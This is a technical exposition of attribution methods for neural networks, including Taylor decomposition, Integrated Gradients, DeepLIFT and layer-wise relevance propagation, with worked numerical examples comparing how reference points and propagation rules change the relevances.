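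The number of pixels helps explain this. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose the score's derivative with respect to each pixel has a magnitude of 0.05, and each pixel changes by one of the 255 steps between black and white, in whichever direction lowers the score. If the gradient stays constant, the score falls by 50,176 × 0.05 / 255, or about 9.8. That is enough to nearly erase a score of 10, even though the change to each pixel is too small to notice.

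A Taylor decomposition from this point would be nearly complete, and all its relevances would be positive. But it would spread them evenly over the whole image, including the sky, because the reference point still contains the object. Bach and colleagues call such decompositions non-informative, which is fair if someone wants to know which object the network detected. The decomposition does accurately describe a weakness of the network, since a faint pattern across the whole image can cancel the network's evidence.

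Restricting the search to valid pixel values doesn't solve the problem, because the altered photograph is a valid image. Line search is less likely to end at an image that looks unchanged, because it moves towards a real image of another class. But points between two photographs look like double exposures. Bach and colleagues expect these points to be far from natural images and to give equally poor decompositions. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids searching among images by choosing a separate root for each unit of the network.

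### References that need no search

Many explanations use a standard reference point instead, such as an all-zero input, the mean of the training data or a blurred copy of the image. For a language model, the reference point may be another prompt. The score at these points is usually not zero, so the relevances should add up to f(x) − f(x̃). If the mean of the training data in the running example were (2, 0), with a score of 3, the relevances should add up to 7, but the first-order terms would be 4 and 2, which add up to 6.

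A fixed reference point is a drawback in Taylor decomposition because the derivatives there are the same for every input, so the method in effect replaces the network with a single linear model. In the running example, the gradient at the origin is (0, 2), so x1 gets zero relevance whatever the input. Root searches and blurred copies avoid this problem because they produce a different reference point for each input. Integrated Gradients, the method used in most comparisons of reference points, avoids it because its average includes gradients closer to the input.

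Both methods also give no relevance to a feature that equals its reference value, because they multiply by xᵢ − x̃ᵢ. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded level is zero and the reference point is all zeros, blood sugar gets no relevance, although a level of zero would be fatal. Similarly, a black reference image gives no relevance to the black parts of a killer whale. If the reference is another single colour, pixels of that colour get no relevance instead.

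Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives for images. The table also includes the data mean and the counterfactual. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes the counterfactual as a point similar to the input but without the pattern that caused the outcome.

| Reference point | What counts as missing | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Any signal | Features with a value of zero get no relevance |
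| Mean of the data | Any departure from the average | May be impossible, such as a patient who is 30% a smoker |
| Blurred copy | Fine detail | Favours edges and texture over smooth areas |
| Most distant valid image | The original value of every pixel | Still contains much information about the original image |
| Random noise | Any structure | Some pixels match the input by chance |
| Training examples | Whatever distinguishes the input from other data | Needs many examples for a stable average |
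| Counterfactual | The pattern that decided the outcome | Depends on the procedure that removes the pattern |

Averaging the relevances over many reference points reduces the effect of chance matches. It also compares the input with a population instead of a single other input. For example, if a photograph of a cat indoors is compared with random training photographs, most of them taken outdoors, the indoor background may receive relevance.

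### What changing the reference does in practice

Sturmfels and colleagues tested their alternative references on 1,000 photographs that an image network classified correctly. They ranked the pixels by Integrated Gradients with each reference, replaced the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how quickly the correct class's logit fell. Training examples and uniform random noise did better than most other references. The blurred reference did equally well when they replaced pixels with blurred ones.

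In another test, they covered a box around each map's centre of mass. All the references then performed about equally, and only slightly better than random maps. They suspect this is because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. They did not name a best reference.

The result for blurring points to a circularity. A test that removes pixels must replace them with something, and the replacement can favour explanations based on a similar reference. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. In the deletion test, which replaces the most important pixels first, the methods' ranking depended heavily on what replaced the pixels.

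They also prove that the problem exists for linear models. Setting a feature to zero removes wᵢ·xᵢ from the score, where wᵢ is the feature's weight, so gradient × input is among the optimal explanations. Adding uniform noise to the feature changes the score by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, so the plain gradient is optimal instead. A deletion test therefore can't show which reference is best unless there is an independent reason to replace features the way it does.

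Picard and colleagues looked for such a reason by measuring the replacements themselves. A good replacement should lower the network's logits, which indicates that it removes information. It should also keep the network's internal representation of the image close to that of an ordinary image. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures, and filling the gaps with an image-generating model didn't solve the problem either. Even when a replacement covered the entire image, the network still confidently predicted some class in most cases.

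Their own replacement is an image generated to make every output of the network's second-to-last layer zero. It improves the trade-off, but its meaning depends on the network, so two networks with similar predictions may need different replacements. The study measures how replacements affect the ranking of methods, so it supports caution about claims that one reference is best. It doesn't measure how much a reference point changes a single map, so it doesn't show how much a Taylor decomposition will change with its root.

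### References for regression

In regression, a model predicts a quantity such as a price, an age or an energy, and a prediction of zero may have no useful meaning. For example, a user is unlikely to ask why a model estimates a person's age from a photo as 50 instead of 0. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should supply a reference value ỹ to compare with the prediction. The function to explain is then f(x) − ỹ.

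They illustrate this with an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the selling price is the higher bid. With a reference value of 0, Shapley values divide the full price between the bidders by averaging the effect of adding each one over all possible orders. The bidder who offers 1,100 adds 1,100 when alone and 200 when the other is already present, which averages 650. The other bidder adds 900 or nothing, which averages 450. If the seller wouldn't accept less than 1,000, the reference value is 1,000, and the higher bidder alone produced the gain of 100.

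Subtracting ỹ leaves every derivative unchanged, so a saliency map is the same for both questions. A Taylor decomposition can distinguish them, but it also needs a reference point, and many points share the value 1,000. The first-order terms from bids of (1,000, 900) are 100 and 0, which sensibly attribute the whole increase to the first bid. The terms from (900, 1,000) are 0 and −100, although the price went up by 100, because the other bidder leads at that point and the derivatives there are nonzero only for that bidder's bid.

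Letzgus and colleagues list three ways to deal with the many possible reference points. One can choose a single point, which may bias the explanation, or average over a set of them, which takes more computation. If ỹ lies between 0 and f(x), one can also replace f(x) − ỹ with zero wherever it is negative. The original root then remains a root, though the cut-off may introduce a smaller bias. This third option is little help for a Taylor decomposition if the original root lies inside the cut-off region, because the gradient there is zero.

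Changing the reference value changes the features' shares of the relevance as well as the total. Letzgus and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting for a new reference value ỹ on five small datasets, using Shapley values as the standard. The first multiplied all the relevances by a common factor to match the new total. The second rewrote the network's last layers to compute the prediction's difference from ỹ, then applied layer-wise relevance propagation. The second had a squared error more than 22% lower on average, because multiplying by a common factor leaves the features' shares unchanged.

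They also explained a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. When they compared a 96-year-old with a reference age of 10, all the facial features contributed to the high estimate. With a reference age of 80, mainly the area around the eyes contributed. For a baby, raising the reference age gave more relevance to the hat and hairline, perhaps because the network associates a pale hat with white hair. These are only three selected faces, but they show how a distant reference can hide the details that separate an input from similar ones.

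The molecular example is harder to interpret because changing the reference value required retraining the network. Letzgus and colleagues explained predictions of the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. With a reference value of zero, the atoms received most of the relevance, which obscured the bonds. With a reference based on the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds, the stronger bonds stood out. Part of this difference may come from the networks, which didn't always agree. When the researchers stretched one bond by 0.4 ångströms, the networks predicted energy changes of 1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts.

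### Is any reference privileged?

Bach and colleagues favour reference points on the decision boundary because their classifier is most uncertain there. If the output is a probability, they subtract 0.5 so that zero marks the point of greatest uncertainty. Using the boundary requires no judgement about what a normal input looks like, and it suits someone who wants to know why a classifier assigned an input to one class rather than the other.

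The argument depends on zero being the point where the decision changes. That isn't true of a single logit in a network with many classes. Adding 5 to every logit moves the roots of each logit without changing any decision. The difference between the cat and dog logits doesn't have this problem, because it is zero exactly where the two classes tie.

A score of zero also has different meanings in the two papers that established the method for neural networks. Bach and colleagues use zero to mean uncertainty and a negative score to mean that the object is absent, whereas Montavon and colleagues use zero to mean absence. A photograph with its building blurred out is therefore a natural root under Montavon and colleagues' definition. Under Bach and colleagues' definition, the same photograph should have a negative score, and the root would be a photograph in which the building is only partly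 recognisable.

Letzgus and colleagues accept the decision boundary as the reference for classification but hold that in regression the reference must come from the user's question. A doctor may want to compare a patient's predicted risk with the average risk, with the same patient's risk last year or with the level at which treatment begins. These comparisons can give different relevances without any being wrong. On this view, the decision boundary is the right reference for one common question, but other questions may need other references.

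This position is more convincing because Taylor decomposition always explains a difference, and the mathematics doesn't determine which difference matters. But a question rarely determines the whole reference point. For example, "Why 1,200 dollars instead of 1,000?" requires a reference point with a prediction of 1,000 dollars, and many inputs meet that requirement. A study that reports its reference point, as Sarpong and Commey recommend, should therefore also state the rule used to choose it.

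The remaining freedom in choosing the reference point also allows misuse. A lender that compares a rejected applicant with an accepted applicant of the same age will report no relevance for age, however strongly the model depends on it.

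## Expanding from the reference and measuring what is left over

The remainder is the difference between f(x) − f(x̃) and the sum of the first-order terms. Once those terms are computed, measuring it takes only one run of the model at x and one at the reference point x̃. Readers need the remainder to judge how much of the score the relevances explain.

In the running example, f = x1² + 2·x2 − 1, the input is (3, 1) and the root point is (1, 0), so the features differ by 2 and 1. One can multiply these differences by the derivatives at the root, the derivatives at the input, or the average derivatives along the straight line between the two points.

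| Derivatives used | x1 | x2 | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the root, (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| At the input, (6, 2) | 12 | 2 | 14 | −4 |
| Average along the line, (4, 2) | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The slope of x1² grows from 2 at the root to 6 at the input, so for most of that stretch the root's slope is too small and the input's is too large. The average slope is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 between the points gives 8, exactly the amount by which x1² rises from 1 to 9.

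The missing 4 is the second-order term of the expansion, which Samek and colleagues write out as

½ · Σᵢⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)

The only nonzero second derivative is the one taken twice with respect to x1, which is 2, so the second-order term is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4. There are no higher-order terms because the formula has no powers above a square. An expansion around the input has a second-order term of the same size, but it has the opposite sign in the difference between the two scores. Estimating the score at the root from the input gives 10 − 14 + 4 = 0, so the difference is 14 − 4 = 10.

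For a smooth score, this error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Expanding from (2, 0.5), halfway to the input, reduces it from 4 to 1.

A large remainder shows that the relevances are incomplete, but they can also be wrong when the remainder is small. For example, suppose the score is x1² − x2², the input is (1, 1) and the reference point is the origin. The score is 0 at both points and both first-order terms are 0, so the remainder is 0 too. The expansion misses that x1 raised the score by 1 and x2 lowered it by 1, and the remainder doesn't reveal this because the two errors cancel. Quoting the remainder as a percentage of the difference in scores can also mislead. It is 40% in the running example, but if f(x) and f(x̃) are almost equal, even a trivial remainder can be several hundred per cent.

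### Gradient × input and the origin

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative at x by the feature's own value. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that it began as a way to sharpen attribution maps. It can also be read as a Taylor expansion around the input. Sarpong and Commey call it the first-order term of the expansion around the origin, but that expansion would use the gradient at the origin, which is (0, 2) in the running example, and would give 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. Gradient × input uses the gradient at the input, (6, 2), and gives 18 and 2.

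It is in fact an expansion around the input that estimates the score at the origin:

f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

Rearranging this gives the sum as an estimate of f(x) − f(0). In the running example, the remainder is 11 − 20 = −9.

Sarpong and Commey also write that gradient × input is complete only when f is linear. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that it lacks completeness. Both statements overlook ReLU networks without biases, which are not linear but for which a short proof shows that gradient × input is complete.

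1. A unit without a bias computes max(0, Σᵢ xᵢ·wᵢ). Multiplying all its inputs by a number t ≥ 0 multiplies its output by t.
2. The next layer then receives inputs that are t times as large, and so on up to the score. Hence f(t·x) = t·f(x).
3. Differentiate both sides with respect to t. By the chain rule, the left side becomes Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(t·x). The right side becomes f(x).
4. Setting t = 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) = f(x). Setting t = 0 in step 2 gives f(0) = 0, so the sum also equals f(x) − f(0).

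The input must not lie exactly on a crease, where the gradient doesn't exist. The function max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), for example, gives the distance between two numbers. At (3, 1) its gradient is (1, −1), and multiplying each input by its gradient component and adding the results gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is the score. At (1, 3) the gradient is (−1, 1), and the same calculation gives −1 + 3 = 2, again the score. A linear function would have the same gradient at both points.

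The mistaken statement does hold for any score that has a gradient at the origin. If gradient × input is complete everywhere, the score changes at a constant rate along every ray from the origin. When the score has a gradient there, these rates depend linearly on the direction, so the whole function is linear. The statement fails for ReLU networks without biases because all their creases pass through the origin, so they usually have no gradient there. Without that gradient, such a network can't be expanded around the origin.

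### What a bias takes away

The small network f = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − 2) has a bias of −2 in its second unit. At (3, 1), where that unit is off, gradient × input gives 6 and −2, which add up to the score of 4. At (5, 3) both units are on, the gradient is (2, −1), and gradient × input gives 10 and −3. These add up to 7 instead of the score of 5, because gradient × input leaves out the bias of −2.

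The proof above covers this case too if one treats the biases as extra inputs. Multiplying the features and all the biases by t multiplies the score by t, and the same differentiation gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

where bₖ is the bias of unit k. Gradient × input reports only the first sum. (FullGrad, another explanation method, reports both.)

The second sum can be much larger than the score. If a unit computes max(0, x − 10), the score and gradient × input are both 0 at x = 9.9. At x = 10.1 the score is 0.1, but gradient × input jumps to 10.1. The difference comes from the bias term of −10, which doesn't appear on the heatmap. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes this kind of misleading importance as a fault of gradient × input that its own method, DeepLIFT, avoids.

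Other scores scale differently. If f(t·x) = tᵏ·f(x), the differentiation shows that the gradient × input values sum to k·f(x), which is k times the score. This explains the 18 in the running example, where x1² has k = 2 and contributes only 9. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this property to obtain in closed form what Integrated Gradients computes by averaging from the all-zero input, which requires only a single backward pass and dividing gradient × input by k.

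Gradient × input is therefore exactly complete for the logits of a ReLU network without biases, and for differences between those logits. It isn't complete for the probabilities, because doubling the input doesn't double a probability. Anyone relying on completeness in an ordinary trained network should check, for each input, whether the attributions sum to the output.

### Averaging the derivative along a path

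Integrated Gradients removes the remainder by replacing the derivative at one point with its average along the line from the reference point to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the relevance of feature i as

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃ + t·(x − x̃)) dt

To see why the relevances are complete, let g(t) be the score at the point a fraction t of the way along the line from x̃ to x. By the chain rule, g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x̃) on the left and the sum of the relevances on the right.

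Averaging the gradient also handles saturation. The score min(1, x1 + x2) is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the origin, which is therefore a root. The gradient at the origin is (1, 1), so a Taylor decomposition from there gives 1 + 1 = 2, twice the score, because it continues the initial slope past the point where the score stops rising. At (2, 2) it gives 4, although the score is still 1. The gradient at either input is zero, so multiplying it by the differences gives zero. On the line from the origin to (1, 1), the slope for each feature is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and each feature receives 0.5.

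A program has to approximate the integral in a finite number of steps. Samek and colleagues' published procedure takes the gradient at the start of each step, while Melander and colleagues take it at the end. For the running example, with (1, 0) as the reference point, the relevances add up to the following totals.

| Number of steps | Gradient at the start of each step | Gradient at the end of each step |
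|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 9.96 | 10.04 |

With a single step, the two columns contain the Taylor decomposition at the root and its counterpart at the input. Taylor decomposition is thus the coarsest version of Integrated Gradients, and its remainder is the error from taking one step instead of many. Extra steps take more computing time. Sarpong and Commey put the usual number of steps between 20 and 300.

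Melander and colleagues timed a similar calculation that assigns the score to units inside the network rather than to input features. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, 10 steps took 293 milliseconds per image, compared with 93 for a method that needs only one gradient. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, the two methods took about 8 seconds and 0.7 seconds per 128-token text, respectively.

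Taking more steps doesn't always improve Integrated Gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from the origin to the input. With the origin as its reference, Integrated Gradients therefore equals gradient × input for any number of steps, and any noise in the gradient remains after averaging. Samek and colleagues treat this as a reason not to integrate from the origin, and use a smoothed version in their experiments.

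Completeness fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the features. Consider the score x1·x2 at (1, 1), an example from Sarpong and Commey. With the origin as the reference point, the straight line gives each feature ½. A route that first raises x1 from 0 to 1 and then raises x2 gives relevances of 0 and 1. While x1 changes, x2 is still 0, so the derivative with respect to x1 is 0. When x2 changes, x1 is already 1, so the derivative with respect to x2 is 1. These relevances also add up to 1, since the proof of completeness uses only the route's end points. Starting the straight line at (1, 0) also gives 0 and 1, because only x2 changes.

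Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats interchangeable features alike, and they claimed that it is the only path that satisfies certain requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to this claim. It then gives four new lists of requirements, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. One list combines completeness and linearity with a rule that features with no effect on the model's output get zero attribution and a rule about symmetric features. These results make the straight line a principled default, but they don't show that it is right for someone who rejects one of the requirements or has a reason to change one feature before another.

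Lundstrom also shows that creases don't cause problems for Integrated Gradients. The method gives the same result for a network with ReLUs as for approximations that use softplus, a smooth curve resembling the ReLU. A straight line normally crosses each crease at a single point, and single points don't affect an average.

### Finite differences inside the network

DeepLIFT reaches completeness without a path. It runs the network on the reference point and on the input, and records what every unit receives and outputs in each case. If a unit's weighted sum, including the bias, changes from z̄ to z and its output changes from ā to a, the unit's multiplier is

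m = (a − ā) / (z − z̄)

This is the average slope of the unit between the two runs. DeepLIFT then works backwards from the score as in an ordinary gradient computation, but uses m in place of the unit's slope at the input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls this the Rescale rule and notes that linear parts of the network use their weights as multipliers. Ancona and colleagues prove that the whole procedure equals backpropagation with this substitution, followed by multiplication by xᵢ − x̃ᵢ.

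An earlier paper on the method, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), requires that the contributions to any unit add up to the change in that unit's output. The multipliers guarantee this because a unit's weighted sum changes by the sum of the weighted changes in its inputs, and multiplying by m turns this into the change in its output. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the contributions of the network's inputs add up to f(x) − f(x̃).

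For example, a network can compute min(1, x1 + x2) as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). Between the origin and (1, 1), the ReLU unit's weighted sum falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. Each feature has a weight of −1 into the unit, and the unit has a weight of −1 into the score, so each feature gets a relevance of ½. Integrated Gradients gives the same relevances, but here they come from one backward pass.

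The two methods always agree when the network has only one layer of nonlinear units. Along a straight line in the inputs, each unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so the average slope over the path is just the finite difference. With two layers this is no longer true. Consider

f = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) + x2 − 1)

at (2, 1), with the origin as the reference point. The score rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line, the outer unit switches on after two thirds of the way, when the inner unit is already on. Both derivatives are therefore 1 for the last third, and Integrated Gradients gives 2 · ⅓ = ⅔ to x1 and ⅓ to x2. In DeepLIFT, both units have a multiplier of ½. The influence of x1 passes through both units and that of x2 only through the outer one, so x1 gets 2 · ½ · ½ = ½ and x2 gets ½. DeepLIFT multiplies two averages, while Integrated Gradients averages a product, and these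 are different operations whenever the two slopes change together.

DeepLIFT also depends on how the network calculates its score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires that two networks that always give the same scores get the same relevances. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it uses only the gradient of the function, but DeepLIFT can fail it. For example, suppose the score is the largest of three numbers, the reference point is (0, 1, 2) and the input is (3, 2, 0), so the score rises from 2 to 3. A network can find the largest number by comparing two of them and then comparing the larger with the third. It can make each comparison with a ReLU, since the larger of a and b is b + max(0, a − b).

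| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, comparing x1 and x2 first | 1.125 | 0.375 | −0.500 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, comparing x2 and x3 first | 1.000 | 0.444 | −0.444 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, either order | 1.500 | 0.167 | −0.667 | 1 |

The ranking is the same in all three rows, except that x2 and x3 are equal in size in the second. The differences are modest, but nothing about the prediction explains why the first two rows differ. Shrikumar and colleagues list how to handle maximum operations among their open questions.

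DeepLIFT also has a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative influences on a unit separately. Take the smaller of two numbers, computed as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2), at (2, 1) with the origin as the reference point. The Rescale rule, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input all give 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because x2 is the smaller number all along the line from the origin to (2, 1). The max unit receives +2 from x1 and −1 from x2, and RevealCancel averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they can be added. The +2 raises the unit's output by 2 if added first and by 1 if added second, which averages 1.5. The −1 changes the output by 0 if added first and by −1 if added second, which averages −0.5. The function subtracts the unit's output from x1, so x1 gets a relevance of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and x2 also gets 0.5.

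Both answers are complete. Assigning the whole score to x2 matches the effect of small changes, since increasing x1 slightly wouldn't change the score. Splitting the score equally matches the fact that setting either feature to zero would reduce the score to 0.

### Sharing out the interactions

These disagreements all come from features that act together. In the running example, each feature has its own part of the formula, and every complete method in the last two sections assigns 8 to x1 and 2 to x2. There is no similarly natural way to divide a product such as x1·x2 between its features.

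Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use this observation to describe fourteen existing methods in the same terms. They expand the score around a reference point and separate the terms that involve one feature, which they call independent effects, from those that involve several, which they call interaction effects. They prove that each method assigns a feature a weighted sum of these effects, so the methods differ only in the weights.

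The score x1²·x2 at (1, 1) shows the weights. It consists of a single interaction effect of 1 when the origin is the reference. The table includes Shapley values, the method from the auction example, and occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to its reference value and measures how far the score falls.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor decomposition at the origin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
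| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Taylor decomposition leaves the interaction in the remainder. Gradient × input and occlusion count it more than once. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, 2 to 1, and Shapley values divide it equally because neither feature has any effect alone. The first three methods violate completeness and the last two satisfy it, so completeness can't settle which of those two divisions is better. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging whether a method's weights are reasonable, which shifts the argument from the totals to the individual shares.

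An explanation can also show the interactions between features directly instead of dividing them among the individual features. For a smooth score, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion has a separate entry for each pair of features. Integrated Hessians, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends the averaging of Integrated Gradients to pairs, so that the values for all the pairs add up to f(x) − f(x̃). This suits a patient record with 20 measurements, which has 190 pairs, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion, too many to read without grouping the pixels first.

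The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero inside each linear region, so adding the second-order term to a Taylor decomposition changes nothing. In the example of min(1, x1 + x2), the second-order term at the origin is 0 and the remainder is still −1. The interaction between the features comes entirely from the change in slope at x1 + x2 = 1. Integrated Hessians requires a twice-differentiable score, so using it on a ReLU network means first replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function.

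### How much the requirements leave open

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau examine how far three common requirements determine the relevances: completeness for one fixed reference point x̃, sensitivity and linearity. Sensitivity means that a feature that never affects the score gets zero relevance. Linearity means that the relevances for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' relevances.

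If a score depends on a single feature, a method that meets the first two requirements must give that feature the whole difference. Linearity extends this to sums of such scores, where each feature gets the difference in its own term. Any method that meets all three requirements must therefore give 8 to x1 and 2 to x2 in the running example.

For scores with interactions, they prove a weaker statement. If f has continuous second derivatives, then for any point x₀ the relevances equal

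∇f(x₀) · (x − x̃), feature by feature, plus the relevances of the Taylor remainder around x₀

where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient at x₀. Choosing x₀ = x and the origin as the reference point turns the first part into gradient × input. Choosing x₀ = x̃ turns it into a Taylor decomposition. For the running example with (1, 0) as the reference point, the relevances (8, 2) are (4, 2) + (4, 0) when x₀ is the root and (12, 2) + (−4, 0) when x₀ is the input. At the midpoint, (2, 0.5), the first part is already (8, 2) and the second is zero.

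If the model is linear, there is no remainder, and all methods that meet the requirements give the gradient times the difference from the reference point. For other models, the paper shows that the size of the second part is at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the score, and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. The bound also assumes that all features lie between 0 and 1 and that a small change to the model's scores causes only a proportionally small change in the relevances.

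Integrated Gradients violates the last assumption. Adding 0.01·sin(100·(x1 − x2)) to a model changes no score by more than 0.01. But the two features are equal on the line from the origin to (1, 1), so the added term's derivative is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2 at every point on it. Averaging along the line leaves these values unchanged, so the relevances of x1 and x2 change by 1 and −1. The theorem's bound therefore doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, the best-known method that meets the three requirements. A separate calculation gives it a limit of M·√d, because the gradient changes by at most M times the distance, and no two points in the allowed range are farther apart than √d. Shapley values with a single reference point do satisfy the assumption, because they combine a fixed set of scores.

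The extension to ReLU networks is less secure. Taimeskhanov and Garreau sketch it by smoothing the creases slightly and then reducing the smoothing to zero. As the smoothing shrinks, the curvature at each crease grows without limit, and so does the bound. The remainder can then make up the entire attribution, as with min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), where gradient × input is (0, 0) but Integrated Gradients gives each input a relevance of ½.

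This matters for the paper's suggestion that known faults of gradient × input, such as a tendency to act like an edge detector, may carry over to every method that meets the requirements. In ReLU networks without biases, the faults do carry over to Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT when the reference point is the origin, because both methods then equal gradient × input exactly, as Samek and colleagues and Ancona and colleagues prove. In a network with biases, the result allows the methods to differ by as much as the whole score.

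## Expanding layer by layer

A Taylor decomposition of a whole deep network needs a root point, which may take a long search to find and may look exactly like the input. Montavon and colleagues avoid this search by expanding each unit of the network separately, a method they call deep Taylor decomposition. They reason that a deep network breaks its task into simpler functions, whose root points should be easier to find. A single ReLU unit is linear in the region where its output is positive, so its roots can be calculated with a formula, and an expansion from the edge of that region leaves no remainder.

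Bach and colleagues had already introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network. At each layer, a rule divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, and the shares must add up to that unit's relevance, a property called conservation. Montavon and colleagues considered the choice of rule mainly heuristic and wanted to derive the rule from Taylor expansions.

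### The backward pass

The following network has two units and adds up their outputs:

f = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

At the input (3, 1) the units output 5 and 3, so the score is 8. The decomposition then works backwards.

1. The output starts with a relevance equal to the score, 8.
2. As a function of the two units' outputs, the score is just their sum. These outputs can't be negative, so the only root is the point where both are zero. Both derivatives are 1 there, and the units get relevances of 5 and 3.
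3. Each unit's relevance is now a function of the features, with its own root point. The nearest root is (1, 2) for the first unit and (1.5, −0.5) for the second.
4. The first-order terms are 4 and 1 for the first unit and 1.5 and 1.5 for the second. Adding them up for each feature gives 5.5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2, which sum to 8.

A deeper network repeats the last two steps for every layer. Like the gradient, the calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

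Each unit is expanded around its own root, so the result no longer compares the input with a single reference point. In the example, the gradient of the whole network at the input is (3, 0), because a small increase in x2 lowers the first unit's output by as much as it raises the second's. Any Taylor decomposition from a reference point in the same linear region would therefore give x2 no relevance. Expanding each unit separately gives x2 a relevance of 2.5, because it receives relevance from the first unit for being lower than at that unit's root and from the second for being higher.

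### Six rules for one unit

We still have to choose a root point, but now we choose one for each unit. For example, the first unit, max(0, 2·x1 − x2), outputs 5 at (3, 1). Its roots at the edge of the active region form the line x2 = 2·x1. The gradient jumps on this line, so the expansion uses the gradient from the active side, (2, −1).

The input differs from the root (0, 0) by 3 in x1 and 1 in x2, which gives relevances of 6 and −1. It differs from (1, 2) by 2 and −1, which gives 4 and 1. It differs from (0.5, 1) only in x1, by 2.5, which gives 5 and 0. All three pairs sum to 5, but the relevance of x2 is negative for the first root, positive for the second and zero for the third. As with the linear score 3·x1 − x2, its sign depends on whether x2 is smaller or larger at the root than at the input.

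Each of these roots corresponds to a rule that gives the relevances directly, without calculating the root. The table adds three other rules.

| Rule | Root point | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | (0, 0) | 6 | −1 |
| w² | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| z⁺ | (0.5, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| zᴮ, with both features between 0 and 3 | (1.13, 2.25) | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | (0.27, 0.55) | 5.45 | −0.45 |
| αβ, with α = 2 and β = 1 | (−2, −4) | 10 | −5 |

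The z rule divides the relevance in proportion to each feature's contribution to the weighted sum, which is the feature's value times its weight. Here the contributions are 6 and −1. The corresponding root lies on the line from the input to the origin.

The w² rule divides the relevance in proportion to the squared weights, 4 and 1. It expands around the root nearest the input, which lies in the direction of the weights from the input. Montavon and colleagues recommend it when features can take any value.

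The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions. To find the root, it reduces all inputs with positive weights by the same fraction until the unit switches off, and leaves the other inputs unchanged. A hidden layer's inputs are the outputs of other ReLUs, so they are never negative. Reducing them towards zero keeps them non-negative, so the root is a possible input to that layer.

Pixel values have upper and lower limits, and the zᴮ rule uses both. It moves features with positive weights towards their lowest allowed value and features with negative weights towards their highest. In the example, the search runs from (3, 1) towards (0, 3) and crosses the edge of the active region at about (1.13, 2.25).

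The other two rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation. The γ rule multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, so it equals the z rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. The αβ rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The z⁺ rule is the case α = 1 and β = 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, the unit's root has two negative features, so that root would be impossible in a hidden layer.

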